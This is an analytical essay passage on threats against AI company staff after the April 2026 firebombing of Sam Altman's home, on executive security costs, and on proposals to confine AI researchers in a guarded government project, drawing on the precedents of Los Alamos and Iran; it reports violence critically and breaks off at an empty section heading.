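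Self-sufficiency makes a refuge expensive. Biosphere 2, a sealed set of greenhouses in Arizona, cost well over $100 million, and eight people lived in it from 1991 to 1993. They grew most of their food, but the oxygen fell so low that the operators had to pump in more. A refuge that exchanged air and water with the outside through filters would be cheaper but would protect against fewer disasters.

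Small shelters could help more people than their owners in a pandemic if there were enough of them. The $270 million estimated for Zuckerberg's whole property would buy nearly 7,000 Fonix shelters at the advertised price. Beckstead's argument suggests that the first few thousand would do more for their owners than for human survival, since some people already live in isolation. The shelters would do more for everyone else if they went to the workers who run power stations and waterworks. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt argued for stockpiling protective equipment good enough to let such workers keep doing their jobs through an engineered pandemic, which would be cheaper still.

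## The 2026 attacks on Sam Altman's home and the guarding of AI company staff

The attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 was over in seconds, unlike the dangers that shelters are meant for, which last for days or years. A gate and guards who were awake at 3:30 a.m. kept the damage small. Most of the threats to AI company staff reported since then have also come from individuals, often with a personal grievance, rather than from governments that want the technology.

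### The incendiary attack of 10 April

In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) gave the authorities' account in a statement sworn three days after the attack. Villalobos alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on Friday 10 April, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and he ran off. Security staff put the fire out, according to SFist (2026), and nobody was hurt.

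At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. Villalobos writes that the man hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Guards approached him while he was holding a jug of kerosene, and the police arrested him. More than 80 minutes had passed since the attack on the house, enough time for the guards there to warn the office, but Villalobos does not say whether they did.

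The main evidence of an AI-related motive is a three-part document that police found on Moreno-Gama. The first part, "Your Last Warning", called for the killing of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. The second was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama also emailed a version to people at his former college that day, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

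Moreno-Gama faces federal and state prosecutions. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The firearm charge refers to the incendiary device, which federal law classes as a firearm. California prosecutors brought eight more charges, including two counts of attempted murder and the attempted arson of an occupied building, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home appears in federal court*. He pleaded not guilty in the state case on 5 May, Newsday (2026) reported.

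His lawyers deny that this was attempted murder. Diamond Ward, a public defender, called it "a property crime at best" and said her client was having an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that there was no evidence of mental illness and that she saw somebody who "understood what he believed his mission to be". Both could be partly right, because a seriously ill person can still choose a target for reasons related to AI.

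Police also looked for an accomplice. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that Moreno-Gama checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April and spent the night of 8 April in Redding, in far northern California, before returning. Detectives wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned the hotel to request a late checkout for him. The call is thin evidence of a conspiracy. It is more worrying that a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to him two days after the attack.

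At a hearing in the state case on 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, a California procedure that can send a defendant to treatment instead of trial. Maxwell had reported in June that Moreno-Gama's lawyers were seeking diversion, but Ward said after the hearing that they were not pursuing it for now, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. In late October, Fortune's account of the case still gave only his plea of not guilty.

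### The gunfire of 12 April

At about 1:40 a.m. on Sunday 12 April, two people in a car stopped near Altman's property and one of them fired a shot from the passenger window, according to a police report described by Fox News (2026). Altman's guards heard the shot, and a surveillance camera recorded the number plate. Police traced the car to a home in San Francisco, where they arrested a 25-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man and seized three guns.

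It is not clear that the incident had anything to do with Altman. An OpenAI spokesperson said it was unrelated to him and that nothing indicated anyone had targeted his home. The charge was negligent discharge, which means firing a gun recklessly and does not require a target. The police did not announce arrests for shooting at an inhabited house, a more serious offence in California. Accounts also differ on whether the shot hit anything. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire, days after Molotov cocktail attack* (Shapiro, 2026) attributes the claim in its headline to the police, but the police statement that Fox quotes mentions only "possible shots" in the neighbourhood.

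Even so, many people saw the two events as a pair. In *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels to the Industrial Revolution*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that Altman's home had been attacked twice in three days and described an escalating pattern. She acknowledged, however, that the two suspects in the second incident might not have been targeting Altman. On the evidence so far, one person has attacked Altman's home because of AI. The gunfire incident shows only that guards and cameras help police find suspects quickly.

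### Threats to other staff

OpenAI had already locked down its San Francisco offices once, over a reported threat that did not lead to an attack. In November 2025, WIRED reported that the company had told employees there to stay indoors because a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI had reportedly expressed an interest in harming them. Security staff advised employees to take off their badges when they left the building and not to wear clothes with the company's logo.

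Five days after the firebombing, a man got into the lobby of Anthropic's San Francisco office by following closely behind an employee who had swiped a badge. He showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it and said that the executive was "going to be killed". *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article based partly on records of the incident, reports that he also said he needed to warn someone, so it is uncertain whether he was making a threat or believed he was reporting one. Nobody was hurt, and police made no arrest. Turnstiles that admit one person per badge mostly prevent this kind of entry.

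Some of the other incidents have little to do with fear of AI. Also in April, a job applicant who had given Anthropic a false name allegedly threatened online to skin employees' children because, he said, the company had stolen his work. Police classified this as a terroristic threat but arrested nobody. *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026) reports that in June a customer who wanted a refund wrote that he would bring his pistol to the office. A bank or an airline could get a message like that, so it is weak evidence of hostility to AI, though no less frightening for the person who opens it.

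In August a user of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, wrote in a chat that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the police and banned his account. He later told the San Francisco Standard that he had been joking and was embarrassed. A chatbot company can see threats that most employers would never hear about, and it has to decide which to report, weighing the risk of missing a killer against that of sending the police to many people who were only showing off.

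People outside the companies have been in danger too, often with less protection. Local councillors, for example, are unlikely to have guards on duty at night. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in early April someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note saying "no data centers".

### The sevenfold increase

Liferaft, a company that monitors the internet for threats to its corporate clients, found that digital threats against AI executives and data centres increased sevenfold between late February and May 2026. This is the most widely repeated statistic on these threats. Liferaft's chief executive, Jonathan Graff, told the Wall Street Journal that he was surprised by "how bad it's gotten over such a short period of time".

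The figure covers about three months and combines threats to people with threats to buildings. Fortune's summary line for Lin's article described it as a sevenfold jump in threats against AI executives "this year", which left out the data centres and made the period vague. Opposition to data centres was growing quickly in the spring, so it could account for much of the rise, and threats against executives could have risen much less.

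Neither Lin nor Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), an Italian report on the same findings, gives the number of threats at the start or end of the period. A sevenfold increase could be from 10 to 70 or from 1,000 to 7,000, which would call for very different responses. They also don't explain what Liferaft counted as a threat, or whether it was searching more sites by May than in February. The firebombing, which was national news, also happened in the middle of the period. Many people will have posted jokes about it or approval of it, which a broad search would probably pick up.

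Liferaft sells monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in a frightening number, though the number may still be right. Ellis and colleagues found police records of several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, so some increase is quite likely. But the sevenfold figure is a poor basis for deciding how many guards a company needs, and it cannot show that the danger to any particular person rose sevenfold.

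### What guards cost, and who gets them

According to Anthropic's share prospectus, which became public in October 2026, the company spent $2.75 million on protecting Dario Amodei in 2025, more than four times his base salary of $654,167. It also paid to protect his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Lin compares this spending with what Meta spent on protecting Zuckerberg.

| Person | Security spending in 2025 | Private aircraft |
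|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | $2.75 million | $97,055 |
| Daniela Amodei, Anthropic | $1.29 million | none given |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | about $22.5 million | about $2.6 million |

Zuckerberg's total includes a $14 million annual allowance for protecting him and his family. He has been famous for two decades and runs social networks with billions of users, so fear of AI explains little of the difference between his total and Amodei's.

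The Amodei figures are for the year before the firebombing, so the spending cannot have been a reaction to it. Lin, citing the Wall Street Journal, notes that Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024. In 2025 its board decided that the Amodeis and their families needed more, citing security studies, growing media attention and business-related concerns. The company did not disclose its spending for 2024, so outsiders cannot tell how fast it was growing. Il Post reports that almost 40% of the main technology companies declared spending on executive security in 2025, up from about 27% four years earlier. Some of that increase probably followed the killing of Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York in December 2024.

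Most of the money goes on wages. Keeping one guard on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, which requires at least five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness. A family that has two houses and travels needs several guards at once. Anthropic's measures also include private cars with drivers and surveillance of the home. Its security programme required Dario Amodei to make some trips by private aircraft, which keeps him out of crowded terminals. Other measures, such as monitoring social media for threats, can cover many people for little more than the cost of covering one.

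The argument for Sutskever's bunker was that a few scientists needed protection because they hold the knowledge that matters. The published spending, however, is on the best-known people. Dario Amodei is a scientist as well as a chief executive, but Daniela Amodei has worked in management. Il Post reports that companies also pay to protect some managers known for central roles in developing AI systems, but it gives no names or amounts. There are no comparable figures for ordinary researchers.

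Disclosure rules explain part of this gap. US regulators treat an executive's personal security as a perk, so a listed company must report it for the chief executive and a few other top officers. A company that posted guards outside 50 researchers' homes would not have to list the cost separately. The lack of figures is therefore weak evidence that researchers go unprotected, although nobody has reported protection for them on a scale close to the Amodeis'.

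Companies have a good reason to protect executives first, given the threats they have received. According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama's list contained chief executives, board members and investors. A man who wants to punish an industry will usually choose someone he recognises, and few members of the public could name the person who led a particular training run. A foreign intelligence service could, but a bodyguard does little against spying.

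Giving 100 researchers the same protection as Dario Amodei would cost about $275 million a year. The companies could probably afford it, given that Meta, according to Altman, offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But the researchers might not want guards, who learn a family's routines, follow the children to school and make an anonymous house conspicuous. Obscurity costs almost nothing and is better protection for someone no attacker has heard of.

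A company can make its staff harder to find by paying a service to remove their home addresses from websites that sell personal data, and by keeping their names off public staff lists if they ask. OpenAI's 2025 advice on badges and logos served the same purpose. A company can also give staff someone to call at any hour about a strange message or visitor. These measures would not stop a determined state, but they could hinder an attacker like the one the FBI describes, who needs a home address and may be able to buy it online.

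Obscurity does not protect the staff who work at the entrance. Guards on the early shift at OpenAI's headquarters faced a man with kerosene, and the intruder in Anthropic's lobby spoke to a guard. Staff in these jobs need strong doors, good lighting, a way to lock the building quickly and enough colleagues on each shift.

### Whether warnings of extinction encourage violence

Groups that warn about AI condemned the firebombing. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the unchecked development of powerful AI, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate. About two years earlier, Moreno-Gama had joined the Discord chat forum of PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. He posted about 34 messages there. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and that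 none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026). Discord then banned him.

In a blog post hours after the attack, Altman wrote that the fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" while they argued about it. He also suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker, published earlier that week, might have played a role. This is doubtful, because Moreno-Gama was in a San Francisco hotel by Monday of that week. If he came to kill Altman, as prosecutors allege, he had probably decided to do it before he could have read the profile.

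The case against warnings of extinction is stronger than the case against the profile. Most people think it is permissible to use force against someone who is about to commit mass murder. If a campaigner says that a particular company is about to kill everyone on Earth, a reader can conclude, without being told so, that violence is justified, even if the campaigner would be horrified. The larger the audience, the more likely it is to include somebody who is unwell, isolated or looking for a cause. Moreno-Gama's document fits this pattern, since it discussed extinction and called for killings in the same few pages.

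Campaigners usually reply that the conclusion does not follow even if the premise is true. They say killing a chief executive would not stop AI, because the company would appoint another one and its competitors would carry on, and that it would turn the public against the cause. In 1892 the anarchist Alexander Berkman shot Henry Clay Frick, who was breaking a strike at Andrew Carnegie's steelworks in Pennsylvania. Frick survived and soon returned to work, the public lost sympathy for the strikers, who had nothing to do with the shooting, and the strike failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known writer on extinction from AI, argued in Time in 2023 that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated an international ban, but he opposes violence by individuals. Critics find that distinction hard to maintain. Most people draw the same distinction between the police and vigilantes,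 though an angry reader may overlook it.

AI companies are also badly placed to complain about such warnings, because they have issued many of the same ones. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Six days after the firebombing, Fortune (2026) said that the laboratories had often fuelled public hostility by advertising the dangers of their products. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* rejected violence but said the industry's "tone-deaf" messaging had contributed to the backlash. It is hard to see why a protester's warning would be more dangerous than the same warning from a chief executive, who presumably knows more and has a larger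 audience.

The risk of extinction is also only one reason people are angry about AI. The note at the councilman's house in Indianapolis was about data centres. Many people fear losing their jobs, and Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Before the attack, Moreno-Gama had posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", according to The Week's *AI: The backlash turns violent*. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing Thompson, a health insurance executive. This suggests that Moreno-Gama got the idea of shooting executives from somewhere other than the literature on AI risk.

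Warnings about AI do not appear to have a strong effect on violence. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Stanford report in which 64% of people surveyed in the United States said that AI products made them nervous, which would be well over 100 million adults. Only one person is known to have attacked an AI executive's home over the technology. Warnings may still have made that attack more likely, and one successful attack would be terrible. But a slight increase in a tiny probability is a weak reason to stop discussing a danger that many of the field's leading scientists take seriously. Anthropic could not stop entirely even if it wanted to, because it has to describe material risks to its investors.

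Campaigners can still argue that AI might kill everyone while being more careful not to call a named man a murderer or publish his home address. Il Post observed in July that the heads of AI companies had recently begun to reassure people and play down the dangers. That is reasonable if they have changed their minds, but if they are doing it to keep themselves safe, the public will learn less about the risks from the people who know most about them.

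Protest groups can also notice trouble before anyone else. Before OpenAI's lockdown in November 2025, Stop AI had expelled the man involved. It said that he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that it had told the police it feared for the safety of AI company employees. Members of such groups hear things that a monitoring company would miss, and they are more likely to report them if the companies and the police do not treat the whole movement as suspects. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* describes young people in the Bay Area giving up careers to join think tanks, non-profits and street protests against AI, and one 27-year-old who led sit-ins at OpenAI. A sit-in may be unlawful and is certainly a nuisance to staff, but it gives frightened people a nonviolent way to act.

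## Proposals to move AI research into a guarded government project

Some writers expect, or want, the US government to gather the leading AI researchers at a guarded site. This would go much further than giving bodyguards to researchers who still live at home, work for private companies and can resign. The model for this is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme for AGI, and the *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from the American think tank SCSP, called for "moonshot" programmes on the same pattern. The idea also appeals to people with other worries. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wanted the state to take over because he thought AI was too dangerous to leave to oligarchs.

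Most of these proposals give little detail about where the researchers would live or whether they could leave. Three texts from 2024 and 2025 give more.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on how to control future superintelligent systems. The company dismissed him in spring 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that quickly made him well known, according to Fortune (2025). He now runs a hedge fund that invests in AI.

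In *IV. The Project*, his chapter on government, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected a few frightening demonstrations of AI to persuade Washington to act, much as Covid did in March 2020, when Congress went from near indifference to spending trillions of dollars within weeks. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, and the core research team of a few hundred people would move to a secure location. He thought the companies might become contractors, like Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the project would not require formal nationalisation.

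Another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, proposes that all research staff work in a SCIF, a facility built for handling highly classified material. They would undergo extreme vetting, regular integrity tests and constant monitoring, and would have "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". A SCIF typically has thick concrete walls, armed guards, computers with no connection to outside networks, and zones that ban even fitness trackers, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Aschenbrenner thought such controls could work because probably only dozens of people at a company need to know the key details of any given breakthrough.

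Although Aschenbrenner described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", he also called the government project the only sane option and argued that an earlier start would be better, so in practice he was recommending it. Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that this is in tension with Aschenbrenner's statement that he would almost never advocate heavy government involvement in industry.

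The technical forecasts have held up better than the political ones so far.

| Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents widely automate software engineering | 2027 or 2028 | Well under way at the AI companies themselves |
| Washington turns sombre and debates an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026 or 2027 | Partly true: senior officials talk of a race with China |
| Companies merge and core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | No sign of either |
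| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Too early to judge |

Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Outsiders cannot check this prediction. *Situational Awareness* (Edison, 2026), a scorecard written partly by AI, graded eight of his major predictions in June. It rated three as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade.

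The prediction about the secure site could still come true, but events have not moved in that direction. After a dispute with Anthropic in 2026, the government stopped buying from the company instead of absorbing it. The closest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with a comparison to the Manhattan Project. It builds an AI platform for science at the Department of Energy's national laboratories but does not relocate AI companies' researchers.

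### Gladstone AI's investigation

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what such a project would need to work. Jeremie and Edouard Harris are brothers who run Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US government on AI security. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and constitutional lawyers. They also toured an AI data centre with some of the former soldiers.

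They concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. Readers can do little to check this, because most of the interviewees are anonymous and many passages have been replaced with asterisks of random length, so nobody can tell how much is missing. It makes sense to hide a cheap way of disabling a data centre, but they also hid the name of a company that a former defence official considered compromised, and some of the tools the government could use to deal with researchers who fail vetting. Officials can ask for a private briefing, but other readers have to trust the paper. Many of its interviewees spent their careers in espionage and might be inclined to overestimate how common it is.

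A senior researcher at one leading company said that well over half of such researchers were born abroad and that a "pretty high portion" were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officers said that China puts pressure on people through relatives at home, first by obstructing their careers or healthcare and sometimes eventually by imprisoning them. The paper recommended that the project question staff closely about family and travel, monitor their communications and inspect their personal phones. It described the government's ordinary clearance process as too slow and proposed private background checks backed by an executive order, so that companies could dismiss people who failed the checks without being sued.

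Harris and Harris favoured new buildings on empty land far from cities, perhaps in the middle of the country, because an office in San Francisco has thousands of windows nearby from which someone could point a laser microphone. Distance would also reduce civilian casualties if an enemy attacked the data centre. They did not expect the project to stay hidden, since everyone they asked agreed that its electricity consumption would reveal it. They wanted the companies, rather than the government, to run the project from day to day, probably under the supervision of the Department of Energy. The companies' investors would receive some of the profits.

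Their recommendation was conditional. They set out the problems a national project would have to solve and urged immediate security measures whether or not one goes ahead. But they called the alternative of China developing transformative AI first far worse.

### The zone in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025, puts the guarded site in China. In the story, China's leader decides to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. Over the following year, the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent, a fictional company. A Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant contains an enormous data centre and secure offices and homes, and the researchers eventually move there.

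The zone receives over 80% of China's new AI chips, and by August 2027 it has about 60% of the country's AI computing power. It provides partial protection. China cuts the zone off from outside networks, and American cyberattacks in early 2027 do no serious immediate damage. But by August the White House has asked the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres. Researchers living beside the machines would then be next to the most obvious target in the country, which is also a nuclear power station.

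The American researchers in the story stay in San Francisco, where they go to parties and share houses with staff from rival companies. The government requires security clearances within two months, and the leading company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect politics, and AI safety sympathizers, who it fears might become whistleblowers. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, remains, and the government catches that spy only by wiretapping employees.

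All of this is a forecast, which Kokotajlo and Lifland write in a note that they hope "does not come to pass". It describes only one possible path. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. In July 2026, their group instead proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

No such zone is publicly known to exist in China, although one should have been under construction by now if the story were accurate. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes AGI as a top-priority project within increasingly centralised Party planning. But state-owned companies and agencies prefer to keep their own machines, resulting in "scattered, fragmented data centers" that compete for the same chips, according to DigiChina's *Forum*.

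### Los Alamos

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The analogies are still worth examining, because nuclear weapons programs offer the best evidence of what happens when a state gathers scientists at a guarded site or tries to kill another state's scientists.

In late 1942 the US Army took over a boys' school on a remote mesa in New Mexico, about 35 miles by road from Santa Fe. Scientists and their families began arriving the following spring. They all shared one postal address, PO Box 1663 in Santa Fe, which was also recorded as the place of birth on their babies' birth certificates. Censors read the mail. Driving licences carried numbers instead of names, and the most famous physicists used false names. Enrico Fermi became Henry Farmer, and Niels Bohr became Nicholas Baker. Residents could leave a limited area of northern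 New Mexico only on official business or in an emergency, and they had to report chance meetings with friends from outside.

At least four people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union anyway:

- Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came with the British team, and the Americans relied on British vetting. He handed documents to a courier in Santa Fe.
- Theodore Hall, an American physicist still in his teens, approached Soviet agents in New York while he was on leave.
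- David Greenglass, an American soldier who worked as a machinist, gave sketches to the same courier as Fuchs, in Albuquerque.
- Oscar Seborer, an American soldier and engineer, escaped public notice until two historians identified him in 2019.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

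The fence had some value, since there is no evidence that Germany, the enemy the Americans originally feared, obtained the laboratory's secrets. But it could not stop people the project trusted from spying. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each scientist to know only what the job required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him to allow regular meetings at which scientists discussed problems from the whole project. The meetings helped the scientists build a bomb in little over two years, but also gave Fuchs much more information to pass on as a spy.

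### The killing of Iran's nuclear scientists

Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four scientists and engineers linked to Iran's nuclear programme, three with bombs and one with a gun. Another scientist, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a car bomb. In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier work on nuclear weapons, as he travelled with bodyguards east of Tehran. Most outside observers hold Israel responsible for these attacks.

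On 13 June 2025, at the start of a 12-day war, Israel openly killed at least nine nuclear scientists in a few hours, many of them at home. Abbasi was among the dead, as were relatives and neighbours of the scientists. Later that month, Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that at least 14 scientists had been killed. He said the losses would set Iran back by years and make it almost impossible to build a weapon from whatever material had survived the bombing.

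Independent analysts were more sceptical. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American official who specialises in nuclear proliferation, told the same agency that Iran had less-qualified substitutes who would eventually get the job done, and that the blueprints would still exist. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in nuclear weapons, thought enriched uranium was the more important constraint and that the killings served partly to frighten others out of the work.

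Iran's nuclear programme grew despite the earlier killings. In early 2010 Iran was just starting to enrich uranium to 20%. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. This growth does not show that the killings had no effect, because enrichment is an industrial process that thousands of people understand, whereas several of the dead specialised in turning the material into a bomb. Israel and the United States also bombed the facilities in June 2025, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the deaths from that of the bombing.

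In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a better case for the importance of individuals, arguing that designing nuclear weapons depends on judgement that people learn from one another and never fully write down. If a generation of designers died or retired without training successors, later designers would have to reinvent much of the craft. On this view, killing 14 specialists does more harm than you would expect from so few deaths, especially if they include the people who train others. But the Soviet Union, France and China all built bombs without Los Alamos's senior staff, so reinvention takes years rather than generations.

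These cases suggest that a large programme can survive the loss of almost any one member because many people share its knowledge, but that this also makes the knowledge hard to keep secret, since any of them could leak it. Hall was a junior physicist whose death would hardly have delayed the bomb, yet he was able to pass secrets about it to the Soviet Union.

AI probably makes leaks an even greater concern relative to the killing of researchers. Researchers told Harris and Harris that one expert could explain some insights to another in ten minutes, and that a single one of these might let a rival train a model ten times more efficiently. Researchers at the think tank RAND note that such insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and human expertise, which makes them far harder to contain than model weights. An attacker who killed a company's scientists would still leave behind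 the weights, the code and AI models that increasingly do the research. There is therefore a stronger case for guarding researchers because they know secrets than because they would be hard to replace.

### What governments already do

China already restricts travel by some of its AI researchers, though it has not built a zone for them. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. Officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. In 2018 Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, at American request.

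Soon afterwards, The Information reported that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had startled American investors that January, required some employees to hand in their passports. The stated reason, Harris and Harris write, was that these employees knew things that could count as trade secrets or even state secrets. Local governments reportedly called recruiters who tried to hire DeepSeek's staff and told them to stop, and would-be investors had to go through the provincial Communist Party committee first.

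Meta had agreed to buy Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of the founders from leaving the country while regulators reviewed the sale. The authorities later blocked the sale. The travel ban seems to have been less about protecting secrets than about keeping a valuable company and its founders within China's reach.

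These reports rely largely on anonymous sources and describe particular people and companies rather than a published rule for all AI researchers. Chinese authorities have long used the same method on other groups, collecting the passports of many officials, teachers and employees of state companies. But the reports show that a government can restrict researchers cheaply and quickly while leaving them in their own homes.

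Democracies mostly regulate what people do with their knowledge. Since October 2022, American citizens and residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and many engineers left their jobs in China as a result. Taiwan requires some people who work on sensitive, government-funded technology to get permission before they travel to the mainland. Neither country is known to hold the passports of a private AI company's staff.

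### When protection becomes confinement

In July 1943 Groves wrote to Oppenheimer asking him not to fly, and not to drive any distance without an armed guard. Groves was sincerely concerned for his safety, because losing the director in a crash or an ambush would have hurt the project. The restrictions also meant that Oppenheimer could go almost nowhere without someone from the army knowing. The month before, army agents suspicious of his left-wing friends had followed him on a trip to San Francisco.

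Protecting researchers and catching spies among them require the same measures. To stop a kidnapper, a guard has to know where a scientist is, who visits and when the scientist travels. A security officer needs the same information to catch a spy. A fence slows people leaving as well as people entering. The Chinese travel advice also serves both purposes, since a researcher who stays home cannot be arrested in America or take a job there.

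Iran's surviving scientists seem to be in a similar position. The Telegraph reported in August 2025 that most of them had left their homes and university posts and moved with their families to secure locations. That month Iran hanged Roozbeh Vadi, a nuclear scientist it accused of giving Israel information about a colleague killed in June. If the charge was true, the scientists needed protection from one another, and that would have required surveillance.

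In Aschenbrenner's project, the state would decide whether researchers were protected, because it wants to protect what they know. By contrast, Sutskever described his bunker as optional, and an executive can usually send a bodyguard home. Researchers would still have their knowledge after resigning, so restrictions would have to continue, perhaps until the secrets were out of date. The American government cannot ordinarily force a civilian to keep working, but it can already prosecute former employees who reveal classified information. In 1981 the Supreme Court also upheld its power to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad.

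### Whether researchers would come and stay

Many AI researchers are rich, live in San Francisco by choice and could find another job within days. Harris and Harris accept that some would refuse to move to a remote place under close surveillance. They reply that many researchers regard the work as a calling and that the best would rather put up with discomfort than be left behind. Aschenbrenner is more optimistic, comparing San Francisco's AI scene to a college town that could move to the desert. None of them offers a survey or other measure of how many would go.

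Los Alamos recruited well, but it did so during a world war against Nazi Germany, and several of its scientists had fled Germany or its allies. Joseph Rotblat left after learning in late 1944 that Germany was not close to a bomb. Few others left, even after Germany surrendered, which suggests that people who join such a project tend to stay. Persuading them to join is harder. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against an AI contract with the Pentagon, and the company let it expire.

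*AI 2027* replies instead that AI systems would by then do so much of the research that losing staff would matter little. This may be right, but it also weakens the case for moving researchers at all. Those who knew the secrets would still need watching, wherever they lived.

### Foreign nationals

A project that excluded everyone born abroad would lose more than half of the leading researchers, if the estimate given to Harris and Harris is accurate. They proposed vetting foreigners rather than banning them, and expanding an existing scheme that gives non-citizens limited access to classified work at national laboratories. But they also wanted a project to take account of China's ability to pressure people who have relatives there, including some American citizens. Officials in a hurry could easily turn this into a rule excluding anyone with a Chinese name.

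Nationality would have been a poor guide to security risk at Los Alamos. Fermi, Bohr and Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physics division, were born abroad, while three of the four known spies were born in the United States. Groves wanted to intern Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, as an enemy alien in 1942, but the secretary of war refused. Aschenbrenner cites Szilard as a hero for urging other physicists to keep fission research secret before the government took any interest.

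Excluding researchers can also lead them to work for a rival country. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist links. The US government kept him from leaving for five years and then let him go to China, where he led its missile development. A modern project would face the same choice of whether to let talented researchers leave if they failed vetting. Harris and Harris discuss the tools available for handling such cases, but that section is partly redacted.

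### Secrecy, speed and the race

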